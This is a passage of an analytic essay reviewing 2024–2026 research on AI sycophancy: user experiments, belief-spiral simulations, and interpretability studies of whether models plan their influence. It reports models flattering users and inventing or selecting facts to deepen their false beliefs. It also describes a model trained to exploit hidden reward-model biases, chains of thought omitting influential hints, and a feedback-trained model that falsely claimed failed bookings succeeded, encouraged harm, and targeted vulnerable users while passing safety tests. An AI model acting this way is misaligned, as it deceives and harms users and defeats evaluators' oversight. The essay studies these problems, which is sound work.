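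The three experiments on users involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit, in which the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either cleared them or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

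The table gives the estimated effect of the approving AI compared with the disapproving one, in points on scales that run up to 7. The first vignette experiment also varied how human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

| Outcome | Vignettes, tone varied | Vignettes, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
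| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Cheng and colleagues also express these as percentages, such as a 25% rise in conviction in the live chat. That figure is the change in the average rating, not the share of participants who changed their minds. It implies averages of about 4.2 in the disapproving group and 5.2 in the approving one. The rating is of how right or wrong the person's behaviour was, so it mixes belief with confidence.

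The effects persisted but were smaller when people discussed their own lives. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to conviction or willingness to repair. One possible reason for the effects is that the approving AI brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving AI did.

This design does not show how much of the difference comes from approval. A participant told for eight rounds that their behaviour was unacceptable may become less sure of being right, which would widen the gap even if approval had no effect. The researchers had no neutral condition because readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. The live chats also used conflicts in which either side could reasonably be right, so some of the approval may have been deserved. These experiments show that people's judgments follow an AI's verdict,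 but they give weaker evidence of how far an ordinary sycophantic assistant moves someone who would otherwise have thought the matter over alone.

According to PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average*, people in the first political experiment by Rathje and colleagues discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them or one without special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, according to a summary by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths. The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, also summarising the work, note that the chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes.

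### When the advice outweighs the flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who used an AI with people who decided alone. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of thirty decision problems, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their choice without a chat, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with an assistant instructed to be more sycophantic. The study measured polarisation as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

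The ordinary assistant was sycophantic by the study's measures. It offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical on all thirty problems. Yet polarisation fell by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. When the problems were analysed individually, ten showed a statistically significant fall and only one a significant rise. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the assistant to increase polarisation.

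The more sycophantic assistant reduced polarisation less, and its users ended up about as far apart as people who had not chatted at all. This suggests that agreement pushes people towards their initial leaning, but that something else in the conversation, which Conlon and Schwardmann think is information, pulls them back. On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant made users' choices more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

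The five-heuristic example can include the effect of new arguments. A user who leans towards a claim has probably already thought of the arguments for it, and so learns most from those against it. If the new arguments lower the log-odds of the side each user favours by 0.7 and the heuristics raise them by 0.5, a user at 60% moves to 55% and a user at 40% moves to 45%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10, although each heuristic still pushes them away from 50% as strongly as before.

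This counts against the second premise if the ordinary assistant is compared with having no assistant. The ordinary assistant moved people towards each other, so its overall influence was not in the direction required for the argument. But it pushed users less towards their starting points than a more sycophantic version did, which is what we would expect from the premise if it refers to the heuristics alone. The first comparison shows the assistant's overall effect on its users, while a developer deciding whether to remove the heuristics needs the second.

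The experiment measured confidence separately from belief. After talking to the ordinary assistant, people were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, by 0.14 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. Their choices also became less polarised. Accuracy improved on the problems with a correct answer, so some of the extra confidence was probably justified.

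Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. These results on reliance seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared strong agreement with moderate agreement. People may prefer some validation to none but find too much of it irritating. If so, users' reliance would give developers an incentive to make assistants moderately sycophantic, but not ever more so.

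Few of these thirty problems resemble a quarrel with a relative. An assistant may be able to supply the arguments about how to split an investment more easily than the absent relative's side of the story. The mild effect in economic decisions therefore doesn't rule out a larger one in personal conflicts.

### Evidence selected to fit the user

A conversation can correct a user's mistaken belief only if it includes information the user did not expect. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) examined what happens when that information is missing. They treat sycophancy as biased sampling, in which the assistant responds to the user's hypothesis with examples that would be typical if it were true. The user assumes that the examples come from the world at large, and so counts each one as new evidence.

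Suppose a user gives hypothesis A a probability of 60% and hypothesis B 40%. Type-a examples turn up 70% of the time if A is true and 30% of the time if B is true, and all other examples are type b. Batista and Griffiths assume that people voice a hypothesis as often as they believe it, so this user mentions A with a probability of 60%. The assistant then draws an example to match whichever hypothesis the user mentions. The user therefore has a 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, chance of seeing a type-a example. By Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence), the user's belief in A rises to 78% after a type-a example and falls to 39% after a type-b example.

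The average of these two results, weighted by how often they occur, is exactly 60%. This holds for any numbers, because the assistant draws its examples from the user's own expectations, which contain no new information about the truth. Across many users, the average belief therefore stays where it started, whatever the truth is. But an individual who keeps voicing the same hypothesis keeps receiving examples that fit it and becomes more and more certain.

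In this model, the average belief stays the same even in a population that leans heavily one way. The 70/30 population in the earlier example drifted towards the majority because its users always presented the view they favoured, whereas here users sometimes voice the other one. How far sycophancy moves the public as a whole therefore depends partly on whether people tell an assistant about their doubts.

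Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people think of a narrower one, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. All the prompted sequences obeyed the true rule, but the researchers varied how the chatbot chose them.

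| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth version, the chatbot was told to validate the user's thinking enthusiastically but was given no instructions about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Participants did no better with the default chatbot, so praise evidently wasn't needed to keep them from the answer. Each group had roughly a hundred people, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, including the one between confirming and contradicting sequences.

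Confidence rose only a little with the default chatbot. The gap between it and the random condition was large because random sequences contradicted people's hypotheses and made them doubt, which the default chatbot mostly didn't do. More people also dropped out before the last rating in the random condition (16%) than in the confirming one (2%), which could have distorted the comparison.

The puzzle is abstract and low-stakes. It also gives people few sources of evidence besides the chatbot, which may be why the default assistant did harm here but helped in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. People dividing money or planning a budget already know some of the considerations, and the assistant in that experiment often raised the ones they had missed.

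### Longer conversations

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who makes no reasoning errors. The user starts with a 50% belief in a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, she voices one side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot can draw on two new facts, each of which points towards the truth with a probability of 60% and away from it otherwise.

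An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever most raises the user's belief in what she has just said, and makes it up if necessary. The user assumes every report is honest, so each one multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood once she has heard twelve more reports for the false side than for the true side. Chandra and colleagues call becoming this sure of a falsehood a catastrophic spiral.

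The study ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Users almost never spiraled into certainty about a falsehood when the chatbot was impartial. These spirals became significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds. When it was sycophantic in every round, half of the users ended up certain of the falsehood and the other half certain of the truth. The outcome depended on what the user happened to say early on, so the users who ended up certain of the truth had no better reason for their belief. Random false reports did less damage than sycophantic ones because they did not build on the user's previous statements.

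Chandra and colleagues point out that their chatbot has no goal of convincing users of either side, and that a settled belief emerges from the exchange without being planned. The chatbot looks one step ahead by comparing how each possible report would affect the user's belief, but it wouldn't need to. A fixed rule of reporting a fact that matches the user's last statement would produce the same conversations, so a heuristic alone can produce the spirals.

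Making the chatbot truthful reduced the spirals but did not end them, because a sycophantic chatbot can still strengthen a false belief by choosing which true facts to share. With two facts to choose from, it gives a user who voices the false side a true fact supporting that side 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. It gives a user who voices the true side a supporting fact 84% of the time, which is why honesty helps.

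The simulation shows that such spirals could happen to a rational person, but it does not measure how often they happen to real people. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while real users can ask a friend, read a newspaper or get bored. The work was motivated by cases such as those documented by the Human Line Project, which had recorded almost 300 people who became highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Without a comparison group, these cases cannot show how many of those people would have had delusions anyway.

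Controlled studies over longer periods are only beginning to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect in its title develops over time. It compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, which presents several perspectives without taking sides, and in two of its studies also with an AI that challenges the user. The researchers can use the neutral version to separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism. The reported effect concerns reliance more than belief, since people who find human interaction more tiring have a reason to return to the assistant.

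There is also little evidence on how people act. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to apologise, but did not check whether they did. Their closest measure of conduct was the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In those messages, 75% of participants who had used the disapproving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the approving one. Conlon and Schwardmann observed real choices, mostly with money at stake, and ordinary AI advice brought those choices closer together.

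### Users who know about the bias

The effect of flattery might fade with experience if users learned to discount it, but knowing that advice comes from an AI does not seem to be enough. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less, but the approving reply affected their judgment of the conflict just as much. Telling people that an AI wrote something is different, however, from telling them that it tends to take their side, and many may not have noticed that it did. Some participants described the approving AI as fair or unbiased, about as often as participants who had talked to the disapproving one.

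Chandra and colleagues also simulated a better-informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but has to infer from the conversation how often it is sycophantic. She spiralled far less often than the naive user. If the chatbot was sycophantic most of the time, she soon noticed and stopped learning from it. She was most likely to spiral when it was sycophantic at low to moderate rates, because its reports still seemed informative. A chatbot that only selected among true facts misled her more often than one that also made up false ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

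Real users vary more than this. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people became sceptical after noticing sycophancy, while others accepted it or even liked it. Two men whose long spirals the press reported had come to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but both carried on. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others, which might mean they had learned to use its advice well. But participants who named flattery as a drawback of AI were not significantly more or less affected by it than those who did not.

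## Whether the model plans its effect on the user

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot could make users certain of a falsehood by following a fixed rule, without predicting where the conversation would lead. The third premise is that real assistants also influence users without planning that influence. Planning would require the model to represent the user's likely reaction and use that to choose its answer.

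Networks represent a lot that they don't use, so a representation alone isn't enough to show that a model plans its effect on the user. For example, a researcher may be able to read from a model's internal activity that a user sounds anxious, even if a calm user would have received the same answer. Researchers therefore have to change something, such as who will see the answer or parts of the network itself, and check which behaviours change.

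### Answers the user never sees

A model that agrees in order to please the user should agree less when the user won't read the answer, whereas a heuristic triggered by the user's words should produce the same agreement either way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) on four recent commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

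One experiment used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, and added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is B", where B was a plausible wrong option. The model was told either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, it was told that its score depended only on whether the answer was correct.

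The user's mistaken belief pulled answers towards the wrong option about as strongly when the user would not see the response as when they would. The models could have been ignoring the instructions about who would see it, so the researchers asked them who would receive the response and also gave them a side task. In one version, an option called RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the better choice depended on the audience. The researchers report that the models knew who the audience was and used this information when it mattered.

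This is the most direct evidence for the third premise, and it comes from current models. Agreement that persists in private does not depend on the user's reaction, unless the models treated their instructions as possibly false. But the comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because the models had been told that approval didn't count even when the user would see their answers. A model that flatters only when approval is rewarded would have had no reason to flatter in either condition. The answers were also single letters, so they could not express praise or tact.

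### The user's claim as evidence

If models aren't trying to win approval when they abandon a correct answer, something else must cause the change. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggest that models treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. A useful assistant has to revise its answers when a prompt contains new information, a process they call in-context updating. On measurement, *BASIL* (2025) similarly notes that a user's statement can be valid evidence, so a changed answer may be a rational update.

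Suppose a model gives helium a 90% chance of being the right answer to a four-choice question and hydrogen 5%, and the user says hydrogen. If users are right 60% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other options, Bayes' rule lowers helium to about 77%, still well ahead of hydrogen. Switching to hydrogen would make sense only if users were right more than about 86% of the time. A model that switches anyway gives the user's word too much weight. The calculation depends on how often users are right, not on how they will feel about the answer, so a model could make this mistake without planning any effect on them.

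To test this account, the researchers attributed the same false claim to different sources. Professors, textbooks and groups of agreeing sources swayed the models more often than the user's own belief did, and a source had more influence when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. A model trying to please the user would be expected to do the opposite. The models did follow the user's own claim more often than one the user attributed to a friend, but relaying a friend's guess also supports a claim less strongly than stating it as one's own belief.

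The models that adopted users' positions also adopted those of sources described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and the source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 sometimes resisted users by keeping a wrong answer.

The researchers then looked for shared mechanisms in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using 512 examples in which a model had given in to a user, they estimated how much setting each weight (a number that training adjusts) to zero would reduce the probability of those answers. They left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated effect, out of billions.

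After pruning, the share of answers to new questions that changed under user pressure fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference, and the pruned models did about as well as before on most general tests. But pruning also made them less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was correcting a mistake. In Llama, a correct statement from a reliable source raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.14 before pruning but by only 2.86 afterwards.

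In a new selection of weights based on examples with reliable sources and no user claims, 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the original set. A selection based on factual recall matched only about 1%. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy gave a match of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but others may be specific to users.

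The evidence account does not easily explain one set of results. Some test prompts expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which is no evidence about chemistry. Before pruning, these prompts changed 58% of Llama's answers and 74% of Qwen's. Pruning reduced their effect too, to 39% and 36%. The models may have read the wish as an instruction, but a model that predicts the user's pleasure should also respond to such a prompt. The audience test used only stated beliefs, so it does not show whether wishes would lose their influence in private.

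### How an opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced the user's opinion through three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. In these models, components called attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers chose questions on science, medicine and engineering that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. They ran each question with and without the opinion, then repeated the run with the opinion, replacing the output of selected heads with their output from the run without it. If this patching restores the correct answer, those heads carried information that caused the error.

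In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching only four heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The share started at 100% because the test included only questions on which the model had given way to the user. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, patching ten heads cut it to 18.6% and 23.0%. Ablation, which switches a head off, is cruder because the head may also have other functions. Even so, ablating a single head in Llama raised accuracy under user pressure by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy by at most 6 points when the user gave no opinion.

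Mostly the same heads mattered when the user described hydrogen without naming it, so these heads don't just copy a letter or word. They seem to pass on a pointer to the user's preferred option, which later heads use to look up the answer. In Llama, the user's opinion begins to have an effect around layer 12, and the model settles on an answer from layer 17.

These results show where the user's opinion enters the model, but a model that planned its flattery would need that opinion too. Disabling these heads should therefore stop flattery whether it is planned or comes from a heuristic. A further test on the pretrained version of Llama is more informative, because its prompt contained the bare sentence "The answer is (B)." instead of a user's opinion. Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the assistant, so much of the mechanism works even without a user in the prompt.

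Later training more than doubled the average effect of the assistant's ten strongest opinion heads, while the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. This fits the covariance theorem, in which training amplifies what the base policy already does, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of raters' approval from that of other training.

When a user asks only "Are you sure?", without naming another answer, partly different heads are involved. In Llama, only four of the ten most influential heads were also influential when the user named an answer. Several of the other six encoded the model's original answer and seemed to suppress it. Giving way to users may therefore involve at least two heuristics rather than one.

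Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, found a similarly localised effect in three open models with a different design, mixture-of-experts, which passes each word through only a few of many sub-networks. They used test items by Perez and colleagues and compared each prompt with a version that left out the user's belief. Intervening only where the belief's signal appeared removed up to 90% of the shift the belief caused, but somewhat reduced the models' general knowledge.

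### Agreement and praise

If a single plan to please the user produced both agreement and praise, weakening the plan should weaken both. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could change one without the other. They used simple claims, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 = 5, and varied whether the claim was true and whether the response praised the user.

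A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Subtracting the average state for responses without a behaviour from the average for responses with it gives a direction associated with that behaviour. Adding a multiple of this direction to the network's state while it answers can make the behaviour more or less common. The table shows the average effect in percentage points. The last column shows the largest side effect on the other behaviours, which also included agreement with true claims.

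| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreement with false claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones are almost the same in the early layers but nearly perpendicular by layer 25. By then the model's state depends on whether the claim is true, even though the model repeats the user's answer in both cases. This difference might reflect only the truth of the claim, so it doesn't show that the model represents its agreement as flattery.

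Agreement and praise can be steered separately, which is evidence against the simplest version of a single plan, in which one internal quantity raises or lowers all sycophancy. A more capable planner could still use them as separate tools, as a salesperson can offer a discount without a compliment. Separate steering doesn't rule out an earlier step in the computation that selects between them.

The praise result is also more artificial than the agreement result. The researchers added the praise to the responses, so the direction may capture what praise looks like and not why a model offers it. They could still steer agreement separately on harder questions and in longer conversations, but they had no comparable natural test for praise. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that earlier studies had not compared different ways of finding such directions.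 How cleanly the behaviours separate may therefore depend on the method.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

Models can plan at least over short stretches of text. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by five. The model can't compute that cosine directly. The prompt included the user's claim to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value that makes the final answer 4.

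The researchers traced this step to internal features (patterns of activity with an identifiable meaning) for the suggested 4 and for division by 5. Suppressing those features moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to arrive at the new one. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares this with how Claude writes rhyming verse, where it chooses a line's last word first and then writes the rest of the line to lead to it.

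This is a form of planning, because a later target determines an earlier step. But the target is a number in the model's own answer, and the traced steps don't include any prediction of what the user will think of it. The researchers' method doesn't trace why attention picks out one part of a prompt, so they couldn't explain why the model used the hint. A prediction of the user's reaction could have played a part in that. The example is a single artificial problem, but it shows that a model can construct new steps to support an answer the user suggests.

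### A model built to exploit its reward model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model whose many habits came from one strategy, exploiting the biases of reward models. Its training data included invented research describing these biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases, left others out of this training, and penalised it for mentioning any of them.

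The model also became more likely to exploit the biases that researchers at Anthropic had held back from training. In about 85% of its poems, it added a verse about the poem itself, though it had never been trained to. The researchers found a feature for reward-model biases that was active in all 100 of the short exchanges they tested, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversational layout from the same texts. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

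If an ordinary assistant had a unified drive to please, one representation of what evaluators like might produce several of its habits, as in this experiment. The experiment shows that such a mechanism is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it, because the training data described the biases explicitly and the researchers trained the model to act on them. The strategy was also directed at the reward model, and a model can represent what earns a high score without representing what a user will later believe.

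Even in this model, one behaviour had become partly a heuristic. The researchers had directly trained the model to recommend chocolate, and this behaviour depended mostly on features active in any recipe and only weakly on the shared features for reward-model biases. A strategy and a heuristic can therefore exist in the same network and contribute to the same answer. An ordinary assistant that works mostly by heuristics could likewise do some planning, which an experiment on one behaviour might miss.

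### What written reasoning can show

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer, so looking there for remarks about keeping the user happy is not enough. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes tests in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models often did not mention them. In VentureBeat's *Don't believe reasoning models' chains of thought, says Anthropic*, Anthropic says there is "no specific reason" why reported reasoning must match the real process.

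A model can leave a hint out of its reasoning without deliberately hiding it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* treats the hint as a nudge, which can change how often a model reaches an answer even when the reasoning never mentions it. A model could move towards the user's view through plausible-sounding steps without representing the aim of agreeing.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust a model's written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests with hints exaggerate how unreliable it is, and that better methods can show it to be reliable. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends checking the reasoning against the model's internals, for example by patching, before treating it as an explanation.

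Later tests suggest that models disclose more when a hint misleads them. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored markedly higher on faithfulness after following a wrong hint than after following a correct one, and twenty other models showed the same pattern. This is encouraging because following a wrong hint is the case closest to sycophancy. But many newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out what the model wrote.

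All these tests measure whether a model mentions the hint, but planning involves more than mentioning it. A model that writes "the user thinks it is hydrogen" might be following a heuristic, weighing evidence or planning to please the user. A sentence like "The user will be upset if I disagree" would be better evidence of planning, especially if removing it changed the answer. Some models trained on user feedback do produce motivated reasoning, so it would be worth looking for such sentences and testing the effect of removing them. Finding none would be only weak evidence against planning.

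### Praise, advice and approval of conduct

Most of the evidence for the third premise concerns questions with a correct answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tested their pruned models on feedback and personal advice, and found no consistent effect. In Llama, pruning moved a score for overly positive feedback from 49.4 to 49.9, while random pruning moved it to 54.5. On open-ended questions from ELEPHANT, the average sycophancy score fell only from 93.7 to 92.7. In Qwen, feedback became somewhat more positive. These models' tendency to praise a weak poem or validate someone seeking advice seems to depend mostly on weights other than the pruned ones.

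These behaviours could still come from heuristics. But predicting a reaction is more useful for being tactful than for answering chemistry questions, and models learn from text with many examples of people choosing their words with a listener's feelings in mind. Larger models are probably also better at such predictions, so failing to find planning in a model with eight billion parameters is only weak evidence that the largest models don't plan.

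The third premise is therefore well supported for agreement with a user's factual claim. When a model gives way to a bare "are you sure?", the internal evidence also points to a heuristic, but it comes only from small models. The experiments show that praise is separable from agreement, but they leave open whether a predicted reaction triggers it. It is unknown whether models plan their effect when they approve of the user's conduct, as in GPT-4o's reply about the litter.

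This complicates the overall argument, because Cheng and colleagues found some of the clearest effects on users in personal conflicts, where the evidence against planning is weakest. An audience test could help here too. Researchers could give a current model the litter post and tell it either that the poster will read the verdict or that only a private grader will. If the model blamed the poster more often in private, its approval would depend at least partly on who would read it. Researchers would then need to look inside the model to see whether it had predicted the poster's reaction or had only learned to be polite to people who are present.

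## Whether the pressure adapts when one route is blocked

The fourth premise is that a steady push on users counts as goal-directedness. One traditional sign of a goal is that a system reaches the same end by another route when the first is blocked. A carpenter whose 30-centimetre ruler is really 29 centimetres long cuts every board too short, so the errors all point the same way. But if the carpenter learns to add a centimetre for each length of the ruler, the boards come out right, and nothing in the ruler makes them short again. By contrast, if someone opens a window and the room cools, a thermostat keeps the heating on longer to bring the temperature back up.

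Influence can be directed, as defined here, even if it doesn't adapt, like the ruler. In the five-heuristic example, each heuristic adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the view the user favours. Suppose the user blocks two of them by asking the assistant to stop praising and to include objections. If the heuristics work like the ruler, the total push falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and a user who starts at 60% ends at 67% instead of 71%. If they work like the thermostat, the other three grow stronger until the total is back near 0.5.

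### Within one conversation

When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered a model's internal activations to change how much it agreed with users, its praise hardly changed. This is what we would expect if the pressure to please doesn't adapt. However, no user reacted during those tests, so the model had no sign that it had become less pleasing. A model that adapts only in response to such signs would have produced the same result.

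Long conversations with real people contain signs that the pressure adapts. El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón* describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent three weeks in 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a discovery that mattered for world security. According to a reconstruction by CNN, whenever Brooks had doubts, ChatGPT produced arguments to keep the story going. It also explained possible rejection by others as resistance to a revolutionary idea.

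This looks more like the thermostat. A model that simply agreed with the user's latest message would have agreed with his doubts. But by then most of the conversation supported the discovery, and a network trained to continue text tends to stay consistent with what came before. A doubt phrased as a question, such as "is this real?", can also be read as a request for reassurance. One case can't separate these explanations, but an experimenter could test them by having simulated users sincerely try to abandon a theory and checking whether the model lets them.

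### Training on simulated users

The clearest example of one route replacing another comes from a training experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from their point of view. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down. They trained the model on these labels, collected thousands of new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

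| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for harmful behaviour | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks about a contested issue | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

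Harmful behaviour increased within a few rounds. It also increased in models from another family, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the tool had failed, and they tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. Training therefore made the assistant more likely to claim the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove those with harmful replies before each round of training. With this filter, the assistant no longer learned to claim success, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

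This goes further than the thermostat, which can run the heating for longer but can't light a fire when the boiler breaks. The discouragement was not entirely new, though, since training without the filter had also produced some. When the filter removed the false claims from the training data, the next best-rated way of handling the failed booking replaced them.

The two routes also leave users with opposite beliefs. A user who is told that the booking succeeded thinks they are going to New York, while a user the assistant has discouraged decides not to go. Both users give a good rating. If this training had a goal, it was approval, and the assistant influenced beliefs in whichever way earned it. That fits poorly with the fourth premise, which requires a goal that explains the push on beliefs.

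Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings. GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful conversations there, and by the end of training it was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. The model trained on the conversations that passed still learned to encourage harm. In an online summary of the work, Williams and colleagues suggest that the slightly more encouraging of the acceptable replies received better ratings, and that the model extrapolated from this pattern. Removing every harmful example may therefore not be enough, although this isn't compensation, since the model didn't move to another route.

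### Selective harm and what tests miss

In another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the trained model encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The prompts described the users who rewarded encouragement as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead authors, later called this a poor design choice, but said preliminary experiments suggested that models also learn to identify such users without the description.

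A model can treat users differently without compensating when one route is blocked. Similarly, a metal ruler that shrinks in the cold has larger errors in winter, but those errors don't change when a carpenter corrects for them. Selective harm is still difficult to detect. After training with 2% of such users, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

When all users rewarded harmful replies, most scores still changed little, although one sycophancy score rose clearly in some settings. The paper had called that increase small, which Carroll conceded was a mistake. In the advice setting, measured sycophancy fell while harmful advice increased. The researchers also mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. In the therapy setting, this improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

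They also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done during training. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die. Occasionally it described exploiting the user's weaknesses. If that reasoning reflects how the model chose its answers, the model was planning its effect on the user in those cases, which contradicts the third premise. But written reasoning can differ from the process that produces an answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

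All of these results depend on simulated users, whose ratings reflect one language model's predictions of how a person would react. Real travellers would eventually find out that they had no ticket, and some would complain. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then gave better ratings. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give ratings like these. It seems plausible that people who want support for a bad habit would do so, but we can't tell from this experiment how many such people there are.

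### What does the adapting

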